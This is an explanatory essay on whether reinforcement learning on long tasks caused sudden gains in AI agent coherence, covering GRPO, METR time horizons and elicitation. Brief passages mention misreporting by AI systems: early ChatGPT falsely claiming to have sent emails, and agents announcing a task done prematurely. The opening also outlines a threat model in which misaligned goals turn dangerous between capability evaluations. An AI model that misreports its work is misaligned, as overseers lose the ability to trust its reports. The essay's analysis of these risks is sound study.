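# Reinforcement learning on long tasks as a possible cause of sudden gains in AI coherence

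## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning on long tasks trains an AI language model by having it make complete attempts at multi-step work, such as repairing a computer program, and rewarding it according to the outcome. AI developers began training models on outcomes at scale in 2024, first on mathematics and programming problems and later on work that takes many actions. Over the same period, AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, went from finishing tasks that take a skilled person minutes to finishing tasks that take a working day or more.

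Training on the outcomes of long tasks may not have caused the sudden gains in coherence, because developers were also enlarging pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and improving the software around their models. The question is whether this training caused a distinct improvement in how well agents pursue one goal over many actions, one that larger pretraining alone had not produced.

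The answer affects how much warning people would have of a dangerous system. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. This works best when capabilities change gradually between measurements. A model with misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend, can do only limited harm while it loses track of its task after a few dozen actions. If a training method can suddenly increase coherence, the same goals could become dangerous between two rounds of testing, without the larger pretraining run that outsiders might have taken as a warning.

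### How developers train the models

Suppose a large accounting program prints wrong totals on some invoices, and somebody asks an AI agent to find and fix the bug. By then, the agent has been through several stages of training.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes it as imitation of a fixed body of text, such as text from the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text with something that plausibly follows. Given the report of the invoice bug, it might write a correct repair or a second bug report, since both occur in the text it learned from.

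Fine-tuning on examples usually comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. For the invoice bug, the examples would be records of engineers tracking down similar faults. Good examples are hard to collect in large numbers, and a model that only imitates them has little chance to find a better method than the ones they show.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its own outputs instead of from examples. Developers used it on language models well before 2024, mostly to make answers more agreeable to human raters. In that older form, each attempt consists of a single response to a single prompt, which then receives a score.

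Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores whether the work succeeded. One complete attempt, from instruction to final result, is an episode (engineers also say "rollout"), and the reward depends on the final result and not on each step. The clearest public description comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model, skipped fine-tuning on examples, and rewarded the model for a correct final answer in a required format, whatever reasoning had led there. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training compared the reward r of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

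A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The number A, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises the probability of that answer's text, or lowers it if A is negative.

Suppose the agent attempts the invoice bug 16 times and the program passes its tests after 4 of the attempts. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing attempt about −0.6. Every action in a passing attempt becomes more probable, including useless detours, whose effects tend to average out only over many tasks. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. Long tasks have this problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SPROUT* that successful attempts are scarce in long software tasks, where one small error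 can invalidate everything that follows. The method also needs a reliable check on the result, so it has helped most with coding and mathematics and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A reasoning model is one trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers or acts. Given the invoice bug, it might list possible causes, test one against the code and discard it before changing any files.

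Fixing the bug is an agentic task. The agent runs the program, reads the output, searches the code, edits a file and runs the tests, and each action depends on what the earlier ones turned up. Zhang and colleagues put the difference from the older training in symbols. Where the model gives a single response a, training maximises the expected value of r(a). For an agent it maximises the expected value of a sum over steps,

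Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state of the environment at step t, a_t is the action the agent takes there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Developers may add rewards for progress along the way. With purely outcome-based rewards, R is zero until the last step, so that one number has to stand for the merit of what may be hundreds of actions.

The model itself only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns this text into actions, gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs the loop of actions. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses for long tasks that summarise the history when it reaches the limit of what the model can read at once, hand parts of the job to sub-agents, and retry paths that failed. An agent may therefore keep track of the invoice bug for hours partly because its scaffold keeps reminding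 it.

### From single answers to attempts lasting hours

The change in training has a fairly clear public starting point in 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with a published training method.

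These models had not yet been trained as agents on long tasks. Attempts in DeepSeek's first experiment could produce long text, up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) later in training, but each ended in an answer that a rule or a set of test cases could check. When Kwa and colleagues tested o1 as an agent, they gave it a slightly different scaffold from most other models because it seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment. Training models to use tools and work in changing environments became a major research subject during 2025, after the release of reasoning models that could use tools.

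At the start of 2026, published training work still used fairly short attempts. In February, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote in *KLong* that tasks in earlier papers took roughly 20 to 200 turns, where a turn is one message or action by the model. They wanted to train an agent to reproduce the results of research papers, which can take it more than 12 hours. Reinforcement learning on complete attempts of that length was infeasible, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit, such as two hours, and raised the limit at each stage of training.

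Their results also show how hard it can be to attribute gains to one kind of training. Before any reinforcement learning, the KLong team fine-tuned their model on thousands of records of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet doing such tasks. This raised the score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, by 17.3 points. Reinforcement learning then added 6.7 points. A model can evidently learn much of its behaviour on long tasks by copying another model, whose own abilities may come partly from reinforcement learning.

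The other obstacle was the time and computation that long attempts require. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (April 2026) contrasts ordinary software work, where tests run in seconds, with machine learning engineering, where a single action may require training a model from scratch. By September, Alibaba's researchers had nonetheless built a system for training on attempts that last hours, with hundreds of interactions and close to a million tokens each. Wang and colleagues used it on the company's flagship model, Qwen 3.8 2.4T, and the model's score on a test of building whole code repositories rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps. Their system gives credit for partial progress when an attempt runs out of time, so its reward is less all-or-nothing than the rewards used in 2025. In October, the *SPROUT* researchers addressed the same problem by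 restarting attempts from saved intermediate states instead of from the beginning.

These dates are dates of publication. Developers may have trained on multi-hour tasks earlier without describing it.

### Coherence

Coherence here means an agent's ability to keep its actions directed at one goal over many steps, noticing and fixing its own errors. Suppose the agent's first fix to the invoice code breaks the tax calculation. A coherent agent sees the failing test, traces the failure to its own edit, corrects it and goes back to the invoices. A less coherent one keeps running the same failing command, starts rewriting the tax calculation as if that were the task, or announces that the job is done.

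Single-step skill is the ability to get one step right, such as picking the right file or writing a correct line of code. Kwa and colleagues measured it with 66 tiny tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely holds a password. An agent can be good at single steps and still fail at a long task. If a task has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and no error can be repaired, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). If the agent makes just as many errors but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, it succeeds about 90% of the time, with the same skill at each fresh step.

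Coherence seems to consist of several habits, and one may improve while another lags. The same researchers read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and gave each failure one label. Failures labeled as repeating failed actions fell from 12 with GPT-4 to 2 with o1, but those labeled as abandoning the task prematurely rose from 8 to 16. If both faults count as lapses of coherence, their share of the failures barely changed, from 20 of 31 to 18 of 32. The comparison is loose, since o1 succeeded at more tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

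A long run doesn't prove that an agent is coherent either. An agent can repeat a failing command all night and make no progress, while one that fixes the invoice bug in ten minutes may have done work that would take a person an afternoon.

### The 50% time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the organisation behind the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For some tasks, including many of the longest, it has only an estimate. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a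 curve to their successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon, and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

An agent with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 6 minutes, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25 at 80% success, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1. The agent completes half of the hour-long tasks, but it succeeds four times in five only when tasks are about a tenth as long. It still has about a 30% chance on a four-hour task. A steeper curve narrows the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. With b = 1, the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, close to what Kwa and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

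The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time an agent can work unattended. METR rejects that reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates, and notes that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them. METR's typical long task is much more like the invoice bug, with repeated debugging in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

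A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that a model is reliable enough to be given two-hour tasks. In a note on the measure's limits that METR (2026) published in January, one of the measure's main authors observes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The author also puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

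A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An accountancy firm's own programmer might fix the invoice bug in ten minutes when a competent newcomer needs two hours, and the horizon is based on times closer to the newcomer's.

The estimates are commonly uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. METR reported in a March 2026 technical note that the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but as its title indicates, measurement is still difficult.

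The horizon's biggest limitation for this question is that it measures more than coherence. Longer tasks contain more steps, but they also tend to contain harder ones. An agent that got better at writing code but no better at noticing its mistakes would also get a longer horizon.

### Three shapes of progress

A step change is a break in a trend, either a one-off jump in level or a lasting change of slope. The alternative is a single smooth trend. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers plot them on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height and steady growth makes a straight line. A jump in level moves the line up without changing its slope, while a change of slope makes it steeper, so that each later doubling takes less time.

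An agent might have a horizon of 1 hour, on a trend where horizons double every 7 months. A new training method might quadruple the horizon once, or it might halve the doubling time to 3.5 months.

| Months later | Smooth trend | Jump in level | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |

After 14 months, the jump and the change of slope give the same horizon, so nobody could tell them apart from that month's model alone. About two years after the break, the two horizons differ by a factor of four.

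Each shape has come up in the debate. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, a single line through its estimates since 2019 still showed the time horizon doubling every 196 days, which is the smooth reading. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that greatly scaled-up reinforcement learning would bring the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. Greenblatt instead found somewhat faster doubling than before and no very large jump.

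The shape of the curve can also depend on what the horizontal axis measures. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose smoothly with the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and with inference compute, the computing power used when the trained model runs. If a developer multiplies that computing power within a few months, a rise that is smooth when plotted against computing power looks sudden when plotted against time.

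The shapes are harder to tell apart in real data than to define. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that all four fit equally well but gave different forecasts. Even if the data showed a clear break, its cause would be uncertain, because pretraining, scaffolds and inference compute were changing in the same years.

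## The case that outcome training caused a step

If there was a break in the trend, outcome-based training may have caused it by teaching models to carry on after a mistake, which predicting text had barely taught them. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who then led the company's post-training team, predicted something similar in May 2024, four months before the release of o1. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that most training data was like "doing single steps at a time". He expected developers to train models much more on whole projects, for instance with reinforcement learning, and thought this would make the models a lot better.

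Patel assumed that models could work coherently for about five minutes, and asked whether extending this to an hour, a week and then a month would take ten times the computing power at each stage. Schulman doubted that the relationship would be so regular. He thought there might be "some phase transitions", after which models could handle much longer tasks, because people probably use the same mental abilities to plan a month ahead as to plan a year ahead. He cautioned that such training would not solve everything at once and that models might still lack taste or struggle with ambiguity. His prediction applied to any training on long projects, including training that scores each step.

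Looking back, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, made this case in a review that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *2025*. He wrote that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks gave so much capability for the money that it took up computing power originally meant for pretraining. He attributed most of the progress of 2025 to much longer reinforcement learning runs on models of similar size. If he is right, the year was close to a natural experiment, because reinforcement learning increased while model size stayed about the same. But Karpathy was working outside the leading developers at the time, and most of them don't publish the size of their models.

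Karpathy also gave the best-known description of a sudden change. In October 2025 he was still saying that agents "just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that three months later he thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", having gone from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving 80% to agents in December. In a February 2026 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy credits the new models with "long-term coherence and tenacity".

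Those remarks don't name a cause, but Willison named one in a May 2026 talk. According to the blog post *Link* (2026), Willison traced the change to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic had run for most of 2025, together with the companies' own harnesses. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, however, Willison (2026) calls the two models behind the change, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, incremental improvements that crossed an "invisible line" where coding agents became reliable enough for daily use.

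Others credit the training more generally. The philosopher Toby Ord considers reinforcement learning a very inefficient use of computing power, but writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that it dramatically improved models' ability to pursue objectives "in an agentic manner". Zhang and colleagues call it the "critical mechanism" for turning abilities such as planning and memory into robust behaviour. None of these people sets out the whole argument, which has to explain why the training would improve coherence in particular, and why the improvement would come suddenly.

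### What text prediction leaves out

Much of the text that models learn from is finished work. A company's code might show how a programmer fixed a bug, but probably not the ideas that failed first. A model that learns to predict such text becomes good at continuing other people's competent work.

A base model acting as an agent has to continue its own work. If it edits the wrong function, it is likely to build on the mistake, because the lines after an edit in its training text usually build on that edit. This leads it into situations that look less and less like its training text, where it makes further mistakes. Robots trained by imitation, known as behaviour cloning, have the same problem. A self-driving car trained only on good driving has no examples of how to get back onto the road from the verge.

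The web contains some examples of people recovering from mistakes, for instance in discussions where programmers debug something together. Pretraining therefore gives models a little practice at recovering, though mostly from other people's mistakes. Schulman thought that a strong model might need only a couple of examples of getting back on track, and that pretraining data might supply them. OpenAI had seen small amounts of data have a large effect before. Early versions of ChatGPT would falsely claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and roughly 30 examples fixed most of this.

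In outcome training, the model practises recovering from its own mistakes. For example, it might edit the wrong function and see the tests fail. If it then undoes the edit and goes on to fix the bug, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the recovery. Nobody needs to know in advance what a good recovery looks like for a language model.

DeepSeek's researchers saw the model begin to check its work, reconsider it and try other approaches without any examples of these habits. At one point in training, its use of "wait" in these passages rose suddenly. In a sample that *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces, the model stops partway through an equation and goes back over it from the beginning.

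This was mathematics, though, with all the working in a single answer. It is probably easier for a model to notice an algebra mistake a few lines up than an edit two hours ago that broke another part of a program. Willison was slow to find a use for reasoning models, but then concluded that their main advantage was in driving tools, because they can plan several steps, reason about the results and change the plan. This is one experienced user's impression, but it is what we would expect if the habit carries over to tool use.

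### One update, step by step

DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means a model that chooses actions. Suppose an agent attempts the invoice bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. The success rate is the same as in the earlier group of 16, so the mean is again 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the size of the group, and the variety of its rewards among the things that affect how informative the signal is.

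The training software then goes through the text of all eight attempts. For each token it computes a ratio ρ, which is the probability that the updated model gives the token divided by the probability that the model gave it during the attempt. The software adjusts the model to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the advantage. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, A is the same for every token in an attempt. The ratio starts at 1, so the first adjustment pushes up the probability of every token in the two successes with a weight of +1.73, and pushes down every token in the six failures with a weight of −0.58. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the push on a token from a successful attempt stops once the token has become 20% more probable, which prevents a handful of attempts from changing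 the model too much. A separate penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek did this with 32 questions at a time and 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

The method gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so a bad edit gets +1.73 if the agent later undid it and fixed the bug. In a failed attempt, a correct diagnosis gets −0.58 even if the agent's only mistake was a typo in the last line.

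Good habits still gain on average. Suppose the agent runs the tests after its first edit in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 40% of those but in only 10% of the others, which makes 25% overall. The average weight on running the tests is

0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58 ≈ +0.35

and the average weight on not running them is

0.1 × 1.73 − 0.9 × 0.58 ≈ −0.35

Opening an irrelevant file doesn't change the agent's chance of passing, so its average weight is zero. Checking becomes more common, although nobody rewarded it directly. Giving up becomes less common because an abandoned attempt never passes and always gets a weight of −0.58.

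Outcome training ought to teach persistence, but the early evidence is mixed. In the failures that Kwa and colleagues read, o1 abandoned tasks prematurely more often than GPT-4. OpenAI had trained o1 mainly to reason its way to answers, so persistence may develop only when training episodes contain many actions.

Outcome training has more trouble identifying good actions as attempts get longer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise in the training signal can grow exponentially with the number of actions, since a correct action gets a bad score whenever a later one ruins the attempt. GRPO also scores every action against the average result for the whole task, even when the agent's chance of success has changed since the start. After a search has turned up the right document, for instance, the agent will probably succeed even if its next action is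 mediocre. Jiang and colleagues found that GRPO trained agents stably on short interactions but became unstable on longer ones, often with a sudden collapse in reward. This is a problem for the view that outcome training caused a step, because the training works least reliably on the long tasks where it is supposed to have caused the gains.

Longer attempts are also weak evidence that a model has learned persistence. The version of GRPO in *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a failure that is twice as long gets half the penalty per token. *OR Else* cites earlier work that found GRPO is biased towards longer responses. The formula may account for some of the growth in the length of reasoning models' responses.

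### How repairing errors lengthens tasks

Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. If every unrepaired error is fatal, the agent gets through n steps with probability

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

and half of all runs survive for about 0.693 / (e(1 − r)) steps. With an error in 1% of steps, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Fatal errors per step | Steps that half of runs survive |
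|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

Single-step accuracy is 99% in every row, but an agent that repairs 90% of its errors can do tasks ten times as long as one that repairs none. Without repairing errors, an agent would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 steps to 1 in 1,000 to get the same gain. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% multiplies the length by ten again, so even steady improvement in repairing errors can make task length grow faster and faster.

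The strongest version of the view is that larger pretraining had been slowly lowering e, while outcome training raised r. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that longer horizons came mainly from greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

The formula ignores the steps that repairs take, but an agent makes only about seven errors in 693 steps, so even at ten steps per repair the run gets only about a tenth longer. The formula also ignores that errors come in clusters. An agent that misunderstands the invoice format, for example, will get everything that depends on it wrong.

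The biggest difficulty is that r depends on whether the agent can see the error. A failing test makes a mistake obvious, but if no test covers a wrong assumption, r may be close to zero, however good the agent is at fixing what it notices. The Decoder reports that Karpathy, while praising the new agents, complained that they make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking.

### Why the gain could come suddenly

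Since a group of attempts teaches the model nothing when all of them fail, the pace of learning depends on how often a group contains a success. If the agent's success rate is p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^8

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 0.8% of groups give the model anything to learn from. At a success rate of 1 in 10, 57% do. *Navigate the Unknown* describes the same problem for hard reasoning questions. A rare success does count for more, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages when nearly all the attempts agree. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65.

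An agent can move from one situation to the other by getting modestly better at repairing errors. An agent that makes a fatal error in 1% of steps completes a 690-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it learns to repair two errors in three, it completes the task about once in 10 attempts. More than half of the groups then contain a success, so the model learns to repair more of its errors, and its success rate climbs faster.

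The agent can learn the first repairs on shorter tasks. It already completes about half of its 69-step tasks, and nearly every group of eight attempts at that length contains both successes and failures. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* gives some encouraging evidence that the habit may then carry over to longer tasks. It compares tasks that follow the same rules and need the same reasoning but take different numbers of steps. Extra length alone made training unstable, but agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones with no further training.

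This fits Schulman's guess that some abilities work at many timescales. It also helps explain how training on single answers, as with o1, could help models do longer agentic tasks. But it weakens the claim that developers needed very long episodes to get the effect.

Raising the limit on episode length can also cause a jump. About four-fifths of the way through its training run, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. The model had presumably received no reward for problems it couldn't finish within the old limit. But the longer answers also used more inference compute, so the model may not have learned anything new at that moment.

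Even if performance on each task jumps at a threshold, the average over many tasks could rise smoothly, because models may cross the thresholds for tasks of different lengths at different times. A visible step in the average would require developers to introduce the training quickly and on many kinds of task at once.

The threshold also makes the effect depend on pretraining, because the first successes have to come from the model as it was before outcome training began. A base model that completes a task once in 1,000 attempts has almost no successes to learn from, while one that completes it once in ten can learn quickly from the same training. A developer who tried the method on a weak model might have concluded that it didn't work. In that case, larger pretraining and outcome training were both necessary for the gain, and it makes little sense to ask how much each contributed, though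 larger pretraining alone would not have produced it.

Developers should be able to make the threshold less sharp by giving the model something to learn from before it can finish the whole task. The KLong team first trained its model to imitate records of a stronger model, and Alibaba gave credit for partial progress.

### What should be true if the view is right

If outcome training caused the step, the step should begin when the training changed. For OpenAI's public models, that means September 2024, when it released o1. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points out that the time horizon had risen only from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which looks like a plateau before the new training. But GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than GPT-4 and probably not larger, so this is weak evidence of what larger pretraining would have done.

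*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives a median estimate of late April 2024 for the break in the trend, which is too early for o1 to have caused it. Some commenters reply that Anthropic may already have used reinforcement learning on code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June. This would make the early date consistent with the prediction, but outsiders can't check it. The threshold of coherence that Karpathy described came in late 2025. If supporters of the view can accept a break in early 2024, September 2024 or late 2025, the date is a weak test of the view until developers say what they trained on and when.

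The faster growth should also be temporary if Karpathy is right about why it happened. He described developers as working through an "overhang", a stock of easy gains from a stage of training they had hardly used. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than developers' total budgets only while it is a small share of them.

If outcome training caused the step, it should produce large gains on agentic tasks when applied to the same base model. DeepSeek found a large gain of this kind in mathematics, where accuracy on a competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The gains on agentic tasks should also be larger for long tasks than for single steps, because the claim is that the training mainly raised r.

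If outcome training caused the step, the gains should survive a change of harness. A model that has learned to check its work and recover from errors should still do so in a plain loop with a few tools. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) offers an informal test of the reverse case, in which the harness stays and the model changes. Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, was already nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out, and Willison had found it too unreliable for daily work with earlier models. With Opus 4.5, the result was generally right the first time. Anthropic could also have improved the harness over those months, so this is suggestive at best. A model may also learn habits that suit the harness it trained in, so losing a little of the gain in another harness would not count against the view, but losing most of it would.

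Finally, gains should be largest where software can check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth also consists of programming tasks with checkable results, but it allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not targeted these conditions in training, and adds that it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure. This result fits a narrower prediction, that models improve most in the kinds of settings they trained in.

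A comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* reports a similar contrast from daily work, with models improving faster on well-defined tasks than at working with METR's own code. Outcome training would be a poor explanation if horizons had grown just as fast on work that nobody can score automatically, because developers could have done little outcome training on that kind of work.

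## Three rival explanations

Outcome training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, so many researchers conclude that it brings out abilities that pretraining created. Other sceptics attribute the gains to improvements that developers made alongside the training, or deny that the trend broke at all.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has. On this view, pretraining taught models to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes, but a base model does these things only some of the time. Reinforcement learning makes it do them reliably, so the sudden improvement in agents came from people gaining better access to abilities the models already had.

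*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from the AI newsletter Interconnects, compares training a model to Formula 1 racing. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season adjusting the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams improve far more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Pretraining is like building the car, and the later stages of training are like tuning it. The essay's example is OLMoE, an open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

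The best argument for elicitation is how little training it takes. Developers used to teach models mathematics with up to 14 million worked examples, and Interconnects points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems achieves much more. A pass-or-fail reward also carries at most one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts therefore gave the model at most about 0.7 megabytes of information, roughly the plain text of one long novel, which seems too little to teach mathematics from nothing.

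But programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from little more than wins and losses, so a weak signal can build new skills if the learner explores enough. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models explore this way. They counted a problem as within a model's reach if any of k attempts solved it, a measure called pass@k. Given enough attempts, base models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning, and they concluded that the base model limits what the trained one can do. They think that copying a stronger model, by contrast, can add something new.

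This is meaningful only if the number of attempts is realistic because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picked words at random would eventually find the answer. They rely on results at 128 or 1,024 attempts.

Their experiments also used single answers, and they suggest that training over many turns of interaction might overcome the limit. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report that training agents to use tools does overcome it, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the same. So the best-known evidence for elicitation may not apply to the training that matters most for coherence.

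Simple arithmetic shows why long tasks might be different from short ones. Suppose a base model gets each stage of a task right half the time, and training raises this to 95%. On a task with 10 stages, the base model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model 60% of the time. With a thousand attempts, the base model has a 62% chance of at least one success, so the training seems only to have saved some computing power. On a task with 30 stages, the trained model still succeeds about one time in five, but the base model would need around a billion attempts. Whether the base model "has" the ability is then a matter of definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because a model that gets better at small sub-tasks it can already solve can then build long chains of reasoning it could not produce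 before.

If the elicitation view is right, gains should come quickly and then level off as the trained model approaches its base model's limit. A better base model would raise the limit. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research lists as an open question whether gains from reinforcement learning will soon run out because models reach this limit.

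### Does elicitation matter for risk?

An elicited ability is as usable as a new one. An agent that can break into a company's network is just as dangerous whether the ability came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Coherence in particular is mostly a matter of reliability. An attacker usually can't try the same break-in a thousand times, because the defenders would notice the failures, so a base model that could succeed once in 1,000 attempts is far less dangerous than a trained model that succeeds most of the time.

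The difference affects how much warning people get. If training only brings out abilities the base model already has, evaluators could give the base model many attempts at a dangerous task and learn roughly what the trained model will be able to do. This would work only for tasks short enough for the base model to succeed occasionally, which rules out the longest ones.

It also matters for developers who publish their base models. If a few thousand problems are enough to bring out an ability, a base model's poor performance as an agent is weak evidence of what other people could train it to do.

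If the gains come from eliciting abilities the base model already has, then the base model limits how large they can be. Further sudden gains would mostly require a larger or better base model, and training one might give outsiders some warning.

### Other changes in the same months

Two possible causes are confounded when they change together, so we can't tell from the result which was responsible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for other models. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of outcome training because, as Epoch AI cautions in its study of whether progress has sped up, developers also increased inference compute and had models write out their reasoning over the same few months.

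Suppose the horizon doubles three times between two models, from 10 minutes to 80, and the newer model has outcome training, a larger reasoning budget and a better scaffold. Each factor might have contributed one doubling, or the training might have contributed all three. If every newer model has more of all three factors, data on more models won't separate their effects. That would require a comparison that changes one factor and keeps the others the same.

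Some people strongly favor scaffolds as the explanation. In a comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a reader argues that agents succeed at the longest programming tasks mainly because these tasks are easy to split up and delegate. The reader predicts less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to "a giant team of low-context humans". If that is right, agents may be finishing months of work without any one of them having to stay coherent for long.

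More inference compute would also let agents finish longer tasks. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued in January 2026 that extra compute might account for more than half of the previous year's gains. In July, after seeing new evidence on costs, he partly withdrew this claim in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026).

Better data is harder for outsiders to study, because developers seldom describe what they train on. Commenters on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggest that developers cleaned up their training text and devoted more of it to software engineering. Unlike o1, these changes could explain a break in the trend in early 2024.

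AI systems also help to build their successors. Wiblin cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude writes 80% of the code the company adopts, and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Such help can't have caused a break in 2024, when agents could finish only tasks of a few minutes, but it may have contributed since. It would presumably speed up work on every kind of training, including outcome training.

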